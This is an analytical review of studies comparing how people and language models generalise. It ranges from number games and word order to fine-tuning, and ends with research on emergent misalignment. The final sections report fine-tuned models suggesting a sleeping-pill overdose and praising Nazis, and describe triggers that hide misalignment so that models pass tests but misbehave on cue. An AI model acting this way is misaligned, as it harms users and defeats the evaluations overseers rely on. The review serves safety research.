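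Human psychology may still predict some of a model's behaviour even if the model lacks core knowledge. For example, a model that misjudges what someone can see from across a room might still judge a liar as people do. Predictions that rely on the order in which human abilities develop are most at risk. If a child reasons well about other people's intentions, we can assume that the child passed through certain earlier stages, but a model may reason equally well without having done so.

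### What pre-training adds

The innateness objections concern what a network lacks before training. But developers fine-tune networks that have already learned from trillions of words, and these networks may learn quite differently from untrained ones.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) considers a network's biases both before and after pre-training. People are thought to learn language from about 10 million to 100 million words. Models trained on so little text are much less impressive, which the paper treats as evidence that they lack human-like inductive biases. But pre-training can give a network entirely different biases from those it started with.

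Meta-learning is one way to give a network new biases. Researchers train the network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. They have used this method to give networks chosen Bayesian priors and to reproduce some human errors. Griffiths and colleagues also regard in-context learning in large language models as a form of meta-learning. This makes sense, since a document often has its own pattern that a good predictor has to pick up quickly.

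This is the best support for the idea that what a model absorbs from text governs its later learning. It rules out a simple form of the innateness objection, that a network must generalise in an inhuman way because it began without human biases. But the biases a network learns can be entirely different from those it began with and still not be human. Researchers who use meta-learning to produce a human-like prior choose the problems for that purpose, and nobody chose the internet that way. Much of the evidence also concerns learning from a prompt, and may not carry over to fine-tuning.

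### Word order without examples

Training a network on controlled text is a more direct way to check what it learns. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, studied a preference that is well known in people. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" rather than "fluffy two dogs". In experiments, people who have seen only one modifier at a time in an invented language still prefer to put the adjective nearest the noun, then the number, then a word such as "these", even when their native language uses a different order. Of 576 languages in one survey, 472 fit the pattern.

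The researchers took 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia and found the phrases in which a noun had more than one of these modifiers. They rewrote the sentences so that each noun kept only one. "These two dogs" would become "these dogs" in one version and "two dogs" in another. They then trained networks of three sizes from scratch, with five runs for each size, and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases that differed only in the order of the modifiers. For each pair they calculated

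Δ = log P(M₁M₂N | c) − log P(M₂M₁N | c)

where N is the noun, M₁M₂ is the order people prefer and c is the text before it. A positive Δ means that the network found the human-like order more probable. It did so in 76.0 per cent of pairs for the smallest network, 73.3 per cent for the middle one and 70.0 per cent for the largest, where guessing would give 50. The average Δ for the smallest was 1.12. If the logarithms are natural, that makes the human-like order about three times as probable.

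The researchers also tested whether word co-occurrence could predict the networks' choices. Adjectives are more closely associated with particular nouns than numbers are, and numbers more than words like "these", so a network might simply put the most closely associated word next to the noun. They measured association by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of P(B | A) / P(B). It predicted the networks' choices only 52 to 54 per cent of the time, clearly less well than human preferences did.

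But human preferences did not predict the details of the networks' preferences. People show the strongest preference when a phrase combines a word like "these" with an adjective, which is where the networks showed their weakest. The networks' strongest preference was for "these" with a number. The two smaller networks chose the human-like order 94 per cent of the time in those phrases. The filter did not target ordinary articles, so phrases like "the two dogs" could remain in the text. A network that treated "these" much like "the" could have learned the order of "these two dogs" from them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same shortcut would have produced a strong preference for "these fluffy dogs".

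Every test used English, so someone who knew no psychology or statistics but expected the networks to follow normal English word order would have been right as often as someone who knew about the human experiments. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld recognise that they need to test other languages. A language whose usual order goes against the human preference would be especially useful, because the two forecasts would then differ. The study also can't show whether better prediction makes a network more human-like, since the larger networks were slightly worse at predicting text.

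### Blickets

Young children learn that balls are round and then, more generally, that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. A child who knows this can guess from one example of a new kind of object which other objects share its name. Psychologists call such a rule about rules an overhypothesis. In a 2002 study, 17-month-olds who spent eight weeks learning names for objects grouped by shape began to apply the rule to new objects.

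*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small networks learn the rule from next-token prediction. Cacioli invented a language with sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" is a shape that all blickets share, while colour and texture vary between blickets. The main corpus had 32 kinds of object, all defined by shape. Seven other versions changed this pattern, for instance by scrambling which feature defined each kind. He trained each of three network sizes five times on each corpus, for 120 runs in total, and registered the hypotheses and analyses before training.

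For nouns they had seen in training, the networks chose the noun's own shape over another shape 100 per cent of the time. On new nouns, networks trained on the main corpus were right 51 to 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Cacioli concludes that this kind of learning leads networks to memorise examples without learning the general rule.

That conclusion is too strong, because the main test gave no example of the new noun. Someone who fully understood that a "zull" must have a characteristic shape would still have no idea which shape it was. The Bayesian model that Cacioli uses as his ideal learner makes this clear. It has a number α that is small when each kind has one typical feature. Before the learner sees a zull, each of ten equally common shapes has a probability of 0.1, whatever α is. After one zull with shape s, the probability that the next zull has the same shape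 is

(1 + 0.1α) / (1 + α)

In the main corpus, the ideal learner infers α = 0.005, which gives a probability of about 0.996. In the scrambled corpus, it infers α = 0.78, which gives about 0.61. The general rule therefore makes a large difference after one example but no difference before the first example. The ideal learner would also have scored 50 per cent on the main test.

In a follow-up, Cacioli did give the networks an example. After a sentence describing a "zull", the correct shape rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 in their predictions. But that shape rose almost as far, to 4.33, when he asked about a different new noun. The networks had apparently become more likely to repeat a shape they had just seen, whichever noun came next.

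The networks may have produced this apparently more damaging result because they could not tell the new nouns apart. A network represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts. The new nouns never appeared in training, so their embeddings were never adjusted, and the network's internal states for any two of them were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.999 compared with 0.728 for learned nouns. When Cacioli replaced these with the embeddings of learned nouns, the difference disappeared. A child who could not tell the new words apart would also do badly on this test.

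There is better evidence that the networks relied on sentence patterns as a shortcut. In one version of the corpus, shape defined some kinds of object and texture defined others, and each group had its own sentence patterns. The networks got the texture-based kinds right at least 98 per cent of the time when given the usual pattern, but only 14 to 24 per cent of the time when given the noun alone. They had learned which sort of word fills which slot in a sentence, but had not connected the noun with the feature that defined it. Cacioli acknowledges that such uniform sentences may have encouraged this, and that more varied text might produce a different result.

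Because the corpus was artificial, the study tests what small networks learn from predicting text that contains almost nothing but the pattern of interest. It can't show whether ordinary human writing, with its many remarks about what things look like and what people call them, would teach a network to expect things with the same name to share a shape. To find out, researchers could train networks on ordinary text and introduce each new noun in sentences that give no information about the object's shape. The networks would then have a distinct embedding for the noun before they saw any example of the object.

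## What people and models learn from the same examples

Cacioli's networks could not distinguish one new noun from another, so their failure to learn a general rule was hard to interpret. Experiments with ordinary numbers avoid this problem because people and language models have both already learned a good deal about numbers such as 16. Researchers can give both the same few examples and compare how they generalise.

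### The number game

In the 1999 paper *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some of the numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. They saw either one or four numbers that the program accepted, and rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others.

After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated other powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they accepted numbers close to the examples. Their ratings fell below 0.5 about two or three steps outside the examples' range.

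The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 are also all even and all under 80, so logic doesn't require people's choices. Tenenbaum explains those choices with a model based on Bayes' rule, in which each hypothesis is a set of numbers that the program might accept. Some sets follow a mathematical rule, such as the primes or the multiples of ten, and others are intervals, such as every number from 15 to 24. The model splits the prior probability equally between rules and intervals. There are thousands of intervals but only a few dozen rules, so any one rule starts out much more plausible than a typical interval.

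The model assumes that the examples are a random sample from the set. If X stands for n examples that all belong to h, their likelihood is

P(X|h) = (1/|h|)^n

where |h| is the number of members in h. If any example lies outside h, the likelihood is zero. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. A smaller set gives its members a higher probability, and its advantage over a larger set grows exponentially with the number of examples that fit both.

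Up to 100, there are six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers, which gives these likelihoods:

| Examples | "Powers of two" | "Even numbers" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/6 | 1/50 | about 8 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 1/1,296 | 1/6,250,000 | about 4,800 |

Both rules have the same prior, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their likelihoods. The likelihoods favour the powers-of-two rule, because four random examples would be unlikely to all be powers of two if the program accepted every even number.

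The size principle is not enough without a prior. The set that contains only 2, 8, 16 and 64 has a likelihood of 1/256, about five times that of the powers of two. People don't consider such an arbitrary set, and Tenenbaum leaves it out of the model's hypotheses, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero.

To judge a new number y, the model does not choose one hypothesis. It adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain y:

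P(y is accepted | X) = Σ P(h|X), summed over every h that contains y

Suppose the two rules in the table were the only hypotheses. After 16 alone, "even numbers" would have a posterior of about 0.11, so the model would give 10 a probability of 0.11 and 32 a probability of 1, since 32 belongs to both sets. After all four examples, 10 would fall to about 0.0002. The full model also includes intervals, many of which contain 16, and these give some support to neighbours such as 17.

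The full model fitted people's ratings closely, with an R² of 0.91 (1 is a perfect fit). A version without the size principle reached 0.74, and a version that chose the smallest set containing the examples reached 0.47. People's behaviour in this game is therefore well understood, so the game is useful for finding differences between people and language models.

### What models infer from the same numbers

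Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. For each set, they asked the model about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each, and compared its answers with an existing collection of human answers.

People and the language model differed most clearly after a single example. People accepted some numbers close to it and some that shared a property with it, such as being a multiple of five. The language model rarely accepted any other number. With more examples, its answers moved closer to the Bayesian model's, and after four they were about as close as people's answers were.

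Bazigaran and Sohn then adjusted the Bayesian model to find out where the difference came from. They measured the distance between two patterns of answers on a scale from 0, for identical patterns, to 1. Before the adjustments, the Bayesian model was 0.36 from people and 0.56 from o1-mini. Changing the share of the prior given to rules and allowing for careless answers reduced these distances to 0.30 and 0.49. The share that fit best was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, which is not a large difference.

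Removing the prior made a bigger difference. The Bayesian model then chose whichever set had the highest likelihood, which brought it closer to o1-mini, at 0.42, and took it much further from people, at 0.66. When 16 is the only example, the set with the highest likelihood contains only 16, so this version also rejects every other number. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini relies heavily on likelihood. If so, o1-mini differs from people mainly in making little use of any prior, human or otherwise.

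Other explanations are possible. The prompt gave few instructions beyond asking for a yes or a no, so o1-mini may have taken a question about 17 to mean "Is 17 in the list?" The averaging could also matter, because each human figure combines answers from at least nine people, while each model figure combines ten runs of one system. If half the people were sure that the program accepted 17 and half were sure that it didn't, the average would look the same as if everyone had been unsure.

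*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar disagreement between people and newer models. After seeing the examples 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people thought the program was likely to accept 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd.

Reliance on likelihood can't explain this result. The interval from 15 to 39 has 25 members and there are 50 odd numbers, so after three examples the interval has eight times the likelihood of the odd-number rule. These models seem to have started with a strong preference for the simple rule. Wu and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a severe disagreement, so it doesn't show how often models and people disagree this much, but it does suggest that better models don't necessarily play the number game more like people.

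### When each answer becomes the next question

In the number game, researchers have to guess which hypotheses a learner is considering. Iterated learning, which Zhu and Griffiths used on GPT-4, reveals a learner's prior without requiring that guess. In one of their examples, they told GPT-4 that a man was 20 and asked what age he might reach. It answered 65. They then drew a random age between 1 and 65, got 51, and asked the same question about a man of 51. It answered 78, so they drew the next age between 1 and 78. They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds each for every task.

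The method assumes that the learner draws each answer h from its posterior, p(h|d), where d is the data it has just seen. The researchers then draw new data from p(d|h). Suppose the answers in one round already follow the learner's prior, p(h). The data drawn from them then follow p(d), the distribution of data that the learner would expect before seeing any. The next answers, h′, follow

Σ p(h′|d) p(d) = p(h′), summed over all possible d

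because p(h′|d)p(d) is the joint probability of h′ and d, and adding this up over all the data leaves only the probability of h′. Once the answers follow the prior, they therefore go on following it. Chains that start elsewhere should move towards it, because the starting value matters less with every round, while the learner applies the same prior each time.

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4 on three kinds of task in which psychologists had already measured human priors this way. They asked it to predict coin flips, to judge how strongly a protein caused or prevented the expression of a gene, and to estimate six everyday quantities, such as the length of a poem or the baking time of a cake. GPT-4's priors broadly resembled people's in all three, though its answers often varied less. For the everyday quantities, they could compare the shapes of the priors only by eye, because the human data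 were available only as figures in an earlier paper.

GPT-4's agreement with people about lifespans or cakes is weak evidence that it learns like a person, because any system that knew the facts would agree with people who also knew them. Cases where people are wrong are more informative. People overestimate how long Egyptian pharaohs reigned, apparently because they have modern lifespans in mind, but GPT-4's answers were more accurate. The actual reign lengths would have predicted its estimates better than human psychology would.

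The causal task is a better test, because no reference book lists how strong causes tend to be. Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether the prior they had recovered could predict GPT-4's answers to further causal questions. For causes that prevent an effect, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.72 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that promote an effect, the recovered prior was barely better, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.85.

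A more basic problem is that the coin results may not reflect a prior belief at all. GPT-4's predictions moved towards almost no heads or almost all heads, as people's do, which would suggest a prior belief that coins are heavily biased. But in an earlier version of their paper, Zhu and Griffiths warned that a chain may degenerate if the learner is not Bayesian. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows how this could happen with coins.

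Suppose a model has no prior and repeats the proportion it has seen. If seven of ten flips are heads, it predicts 70 heads in the next 100. The researchers then simulate ten flips of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and may get eight heads, or six. The proportion changes from round to round until all ten flips come out the same way, and then it stays fixed. Every chain therefore ends in all heads or all tails, even though the model has no prior belief about coins. On average, 70 per cent of the chains that start with seven heads end in all heads.

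Cui and Yu therefore propose starting the chains from different values. Chains from a model with a real prior should all reach the same final distribution, whereas chains from a model that repeats proportions will end in different places depending on where they started. GPT-4o mini followed the second pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave consistent results, but their priors centred on a fair coin, unlike the human one. GPT-4o nearly always ended with all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads. For lifespans, each model's final distribution was the same whatever the starting age.

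Cui and Yu did not test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths used, so they have not shown that its coin prior was false. But the match with people is weak evidence when a model without any prior could produce it. People who repeat the proportions they see would also produce this pattern, so the human coin prior might need the same check.

### Who is better at chess?

All of these experiments used in-context learning. Developers mostly want to know what fine-tuning will do, but far fewer studies compare people with fine-tuned models. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland gave people new facts to learn and fine-tuned three models on the same facts.

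The facts were an invented ranking of Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by skill at chess. In the learning stage, each question concerned two neighbours in the ranking and always named them in the same order. For example, learners judged whether "Lincoln is better than Presley" was true or false, then saw the correct answer. The test covered every pair in both orders. Some questions reversed a familiar one, such as "Presley is worse than Lincoln". Others required learners to combine facts. If Lincoln is better than Presley and Presley is better than Kennedy, then Lincoln is better than Kennedy.

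Han and McClelland recruited 72 people online, who went through the learning questions 20 times, and analysed results from the 54 who got at least 80 per cent right in the last four rounds. The models were DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned each model five times on each of 12 rankings, going through the questions 75 times.

| Measure | People | Fine-tuned models |
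|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to exceed 90% on the learning questions | 10 | 35 |
| Accuracy on the learning questions at the end | about 97% | 100% |
| Test accuracy when Einstein ranked above Presley | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Test accuracy when Presley ranked above Einstein | 85.8% | 72.8% |

The models remembered the examples better than people did but generalised worse. They did no better than guessing on reversed questions, while people's accuracy stayed high on every type of question. The models' overall scores overstate how well they generalised, because a fifth of the test questions were repeated from the learning stage and the models always got those right.

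Some of the human advantage comes from the analysis, because Han and McClelland excluded the 18 people who had learned least but did not need to exclude any models. But this exclusion could hardly explain why models that had learned every fact performed at chance when the names swapped places.

People and models both presumably expected Einstein to be better at chess than Presley, and both did worse when the ranking contradicted this. Han and McClelland conclude that prior expectations influenced the models more. Their evidence for this is weak, because the gap in performance was 5.8 percentage points for the models and 4.6 for people. Only the models' gap was statistically significant, but there were more than three times as many training runs as participants. The experiment does show that a model can share people's expectations about the world without generalising as they do.

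The same models did better on the test questions with in-context learning than with fine-tuning, although they still did worse than people. Han and McClelland put five rounds of questions and answers in the prompt before the test questions. The models scored above 90 per cent on the learning questions within two rounds.

In-context learning probably has the advantage here because the prompt contains all the facts. A model asked whether Presley is worse than Lincoln can use the statement that Lincoln is better than Presley and combine it with others. Fine-tuning makes "true" more probable after one particular sentence, but this doesn't require the model's answer to the reversed sentence to change.

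A model given the facts in its prompt still has to combine them. When Han and McClelland gave Llama 3.1 the finished ranking in its prompt, it answered almost perfectly. Of the 54 people, 29 reported having the whole ranking in mind while learning, and 37 during the test. People who reported this scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others. Han and McClelland think that people do well because they reorganise what they learn without being told to. But people reported this after the test, and those who had learned the facts well may simply have found it easier to form a ranking.

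Learner-based forecasts usually assume that someone who learns a fact also learns what plainly follows from it. A forecast of the reversed answers based on that assumption would have been right for people but wrong for all three fine-tuned models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models or other ways of fine-tuning might do better.

### Two ways of learning in the same model

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found a case where in-context learning does not generalise better than fine-tuning, although the chess task might suggest that it always does. They invented languages whose "sentences" are meaningless strings of symbols, such as digits. In one language, a rule replaces a placeholder with either "9 8 7" or "8 7", each with a probability of one half, and a series of such rules builds the whole string. Because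 the languages were new, the strings could not have been in the models' pre-training data.

The researchers gave 18 base models up to 1,024 example strings, through fine-tuning or, as far as the strings would fit, in the prompt. They then checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to new correct strings than to strings with a single error. They measured this with AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. After 512 examples, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more between models. With at most 32 examples, model-family averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

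Fine-tuning lost this advantage when the researchers changed some of the grammar's rules for the test. Both methods then did about equally well, and they succeeded only on the language closest to the original. Which method generalises better therefore depends on the kind of generalisation being tested. Fine-tuning was better at recognising new strings from the language used in training, while in the chess task it failed on sentences that followed from the training data but looked different.

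Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning and in-context learning have the same inductive bias. For each test string, they calculated the average of −log p over its tokens, the same measure that pre-training lowers. A high value means that the model gave the string's tokens low probabilities. They then correlated the values from the two methods. The correlation would be close to 1 if the same strings were hard for both.

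The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and they tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Ghosh and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning and in-context learning pick up patterns in similar ways at first, and in increasingly different ways as they master the language. But the correlations may have fallen partly because fine-tuning had learned more. With many examples, it had almost mastered the language, while in-context learning often had not.

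Even so, a prior that researchers measure through prompts may not be the one that governs fine-tuning. This limits what a developer can learn from the number game and iterated learning, since the models' parameters stayed fixed in both. The problem is probably worse with large training sets, where Ghosh and colleagues found the least agreement. But they tested only base models of up to 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that this pattern holds for assistants or for moral behaviour.

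### From numbers to morals

None of these learning tasks concerns values or character, so they cannot be used to test observer-based forecasts. An observer cannot judge someone's honesty from a list of powers of two, for example. The tasks also contain nothing like an excuse, a temptation or a reward for doing wrong.

Wu and colleagues gave 50 language models the instructions and questions from 258 psychology experiments, including some on moral judgements, such as blame and whether an action is permissible. On the text-only experiments, the best model's average answers matched people's with an R² of 0.59. By splitting the human participants into two groups, the researchers estimated that two full samples of people would match each other with an R² of 0.93.

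Unreliable human data can't explain most of the gap between models' answers and people's. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments, some of which used images or video, with 521 new participants. The new answers matched the original human ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models generally came closer to people, but even the best model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another on the same topic. A model that assigns blame as people do in one story may therefore not do so in the next.

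These experiments also measured only the answers of finished models, so they can't show how a model's judgements would change under new training.

The chess results do not settle that question either. The ranking was new to the models, so fine-tuning had to supply both the facts and the connections between them. By contrast, pre-training text already describes many people who are consistently honest or cruel from one situation to the next. Fine-tuning on a few cruel answers might only have to make a familiar kind of character more probable, so a model that cannot reverse a sentence about Presley could still generalise widely from those answers.

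## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In the chess experiment, fine-tuned models learned every example but missed conclusions that most people would draw. But fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change a model in ways unrelated to the task. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026.

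### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 short exchanges about programming. In these exchanges, a user who sounded like a novice asked for code, such as code to copy a file, and the assistant supplied code that an attacker could exploit, without warning the user. The researchers had removed comments from the code and searched it for security-related words, so nothing in the examples labelled the code as dangerous.

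They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. When a user said they were bored, the model sometimes suggested taking a large number of sleeping pills. It also sometimes named leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment.

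Owain Evans, the paper's senior author, told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on a set they had registered in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost none in thousands of attempts. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still friendly and ethical. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, it might name the architects of the Holocaust on one attempt and Gandhi and Martin Luther King on the next. Training on the examples several times instead of once made little difference.

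The researchers also trained models on other data to find out what caused the change. The table combines results from Evans's interview and the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports on the *Nature* paper and the replies to them.

| What the model learned from | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | 20% on selected questions, 6% on registered ones |
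| Secure code, in response to almost the same requests | None, or 1 to 2% |
| The same insecure code, which the user had asked for | No broad misalignment |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Very few |
| Insecure code after a trigger in the prompt, secure code otherwise | Only when the trigger was present |
| Lists of numbers with sinister associations | Yes, but not after training on ordinary numbers |
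| Insecure code in the prompt, with no fine-tuning | None |

The last row is another case where in-context learning and fine-tuning on similar material produce different results. A developer who tested the insecure code in a prompt would have had no warning of what fine-tuning on it would do.

Models also differed widely. In the *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the registered questions about 3 per cent of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied with much higher rates for the newer GPT-4.1, and cited a later study in which it gave misaligned answers 48 per cent of the time after training on insecure code. They also found the effect in a base model, although they had to pose their questions as code for it to complete, so the training that turns a base model into an assistant is probably not the cause.

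### The same code for a good reason

In the most informative control, the code was the same, but the user asked for it to be insecure and gave a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Training on these exchanges did not make the model broadly misaligned.

The assistant's code was identical in both datasets, so the code alone cannot have caused the misbehaviour. If flawed code damaged the model, or if its vocabulary were too closely associated with hacking and violence, the control model should have misbehaved too. What the model learned depended on the conversation around the code. All three psychological forecasts allowed for this, which favours them over any forecast that considers only the assistant's answers.

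One referee read the control differently in the *Peer Review File*, suggesting that the model may not recognise deception at all and that the educational requests may simply be strong, harmless cues that prevent the wider change. Betley and colleagues replied that bad medical or financial advice has the same broad effect as insecure code, and that subtle errors cause slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This is a good argument against attributing the effect to the vocabulary of code, but it doesn't really address the referee's point, because changing the subject of the advice doesn't test the effect of changing the reason for giving it.

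In the trigger experiment, the model learned to behave badly when a particular cue appeared and normally when it did not. The control model might likewise have learned to behave badly only when security classes are mentioned, which neutral questions about dinner parties would not reveal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which some remedies hid misalignment this way, and models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when certain cues appeared. We wouldn't expect a programmer who once wrote flawed code for a class to turn malicious whenever somebody mentioned the class. Developers who use inoculation prompting need to check for the same problem, because it relies on a similar change to the request.

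### How large the effect is

The reported share of misaligned answers depends heavily on how researchers score them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers several times, changing the judge model and small details such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. The share ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also criticise many studies for using only about 50 questions, and some for using fewer than ten.

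Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets that were odd but harmless. Of its coherent answers, 5.88 per cent counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 per cent after training on scatological answers. Unusual taste is no reason to think that a person wants to hurt anyone. Either the judges were counting something other than malice, or strange data of any kind can weaken a model's good behaviour. These rates are close to GPT-4o's 6 per cent, but the models and the training differed, so it is better to compare GPT-4o with its own secure-code control, where misalignment was much rarer.

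Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, argue that the usual scoring groups together three different behaviours. A model trained on risky financial advice may give more of it when asked about money, as it was trained to do. It may bring up finance when answering an open question such as "What is your wish?", which they regard as a kind of overfitting. Or it may become hostile to people in general, which is the only one of the three they think should be called emergent misalignment.

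Hao and Andrews fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on ordinary datasets such as customer-service conversations and fantasy stories. Several of the resulting models appeared misaligned under the usual scoring. But the fiction model had answered a novice's question about scuba diving with a long comic ramble, and the customer-service model seemed to lack the knowledge that pushing a metal rod into an electrical socket is dangerous. When Hao and Andrews told the judge what the training data contained and asked it to count only the third kind of answer, the misalignment rates fell. Only the finance and fiction models still showed traces of emergent misalignment, on some types of question.

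Betley replied in the comments that he had checked many of GPT-4o's answers by hand while developing the judge's instructions, which already excluded stray code. He thought the difference between a true rate of 15 per cent and one of 5 mattered little for whether the effect exists, but was crucial for comparing models. This is a fair defence of the original finding, because answers such as the one about a dinner party for Nazis have nothing to do with programming. But a threefold error is serious for a forecaster, who needs to know how often a model will misbehave.

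Domingues and colleagues tried to measure the effect more carefully. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 questions, leaving out any that concerned the subject of the training. They measured each change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is how often the model misbehaved before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it did so afterwards. If deception rises from 60 to 80 per cent, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has moved half of the way to its maximum.

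The average Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Some of this range may have technical causes, since Ministral also lost some of its general ability and the fine-tuning method left parts of Qwen3.8's unusual network untouched. Each combination had only one training run. The other six models still ranged from 0.079 to 0.306. On Betley's eight selected questions, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4o.

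These differences are a problem for forecasts based on human psychology alone. The comparisons with a programmer and with an onlooker are based only on the training examples, so they lead to the same prediction for every model. A developer might use them to identify worrying data, but not to predict whether a particular model will react to that data strongly or not at all.

### What the experts expected

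Before releasing their results, Betley and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and AI safety researchers. Evans told Filan that "people really did not predict this kind of thing". In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) cite a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. They take this as a sign that researchers poorly understand the inductive biases of language models.

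Evans does not say how many people answered, how the questions were worded or how the answers were distributed, so it is hard to tell how badly the experts did. An expert who gave the result a probability of 5 per cent was surprised, but may still be a good forecaster, since events with that probability should happen one time in twenty. It also matters what the experts had to predict, because someone who expected the fine-tuned model to answer most questions normally would have been right.

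The researchers had not predicted the effect either. They were testing whether models can describe their own behaviour, and noticed that models trained on insecure code rated their own alignment low. Betley then asked the models some open-ended questions to check whether the low ratings were accurate. Evans was sceptical at first, and the team worried that fine-tuning had simply broken the model.

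The survey is weak evidence against psychological intuition, because we don't know that the experts thought about character at all. They had a lifetime's practice at judging it, so more of them might have predicted the result if models generalised in an obviously human way. But Domingues and colleagues say that people normally expect narrow fine-tuning to change how a model does the task and little else. An expert who relied on that rule would have predicted wrongly without using any psychology.

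If the experts did reason psychologically, a comparison with a programmer would have led them to expect too little change, while a comparison with an onlooker would have come closer. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts' unaided judgement was poor, but weak evidence about observer-based prediction. Asking half of the respondents to describe the programmer's character before making a forecast would give stronger evidence about such prediction.

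After seeing the result, one referee argued in the *Peer Review File* that it should not surprise anyone, because earlier work had found a single internal feature that controls whether a model refuses requests, and a narrow dataset could disable it. Betley and colleagues replied that a model that no longer refuses differs from a malicious one. Their models trained to comply with harmful requests would help a user do harm, but rarely gave misaligned answers to innocent questions. The referee's explanation sounded plausible, but it would have led to the wrong forecast. The explanation that the Assistant takes on a malicious character also came after the result, so it still needs to predict new cases correctly.

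### Why models learn more than the task

Two rules fit the 6,000 examples, "write insecure code for novices" and "be malicious", much as shape and colour both separated the apples from the pears. Soligo and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning tends to produce the second, broader rule, even though the first seems more natural to learn because every example is about code.

They first built datasets with a stronger effect. GPT-4o wrote harmless questions on a subject such as medicine, and gave each a subtly wrong answer for the misaligned dataset and a correct one for comparison. In the slides for a talk on the work, Soligo and colleagues report that every model they fine-tuned on such data, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned but still gave coherent answers.

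The researchers then tried to train a model that would give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise. Mixing in good advice on many other subjects did not work. Other researchers have found that enough harmless examples can prevent the broad change. According to a summary in the *Peer Review File*, misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up at least 25 per cent of the training data for medical advice and 75 per cent for insecure code. Mixing may weaken the whole effect more easily than it confines the effect to one subject.

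Soligo and colleagues succeeded by penalising changes outside medicine directly. In outline, training lowered

loss on the bad medical answers + λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from those it made before fine-tuning. For a single prediction, it is

Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)], summed over all possible tokens x

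where p and q are the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to x. If nothing has changed, every fraction is 1 and the sum is zero. If one version gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the other version has these reversed, the sum is about 1.76. A model trained with this penalty can learn the bad medical advice, but pays for any change in how it talks about history or boredom.

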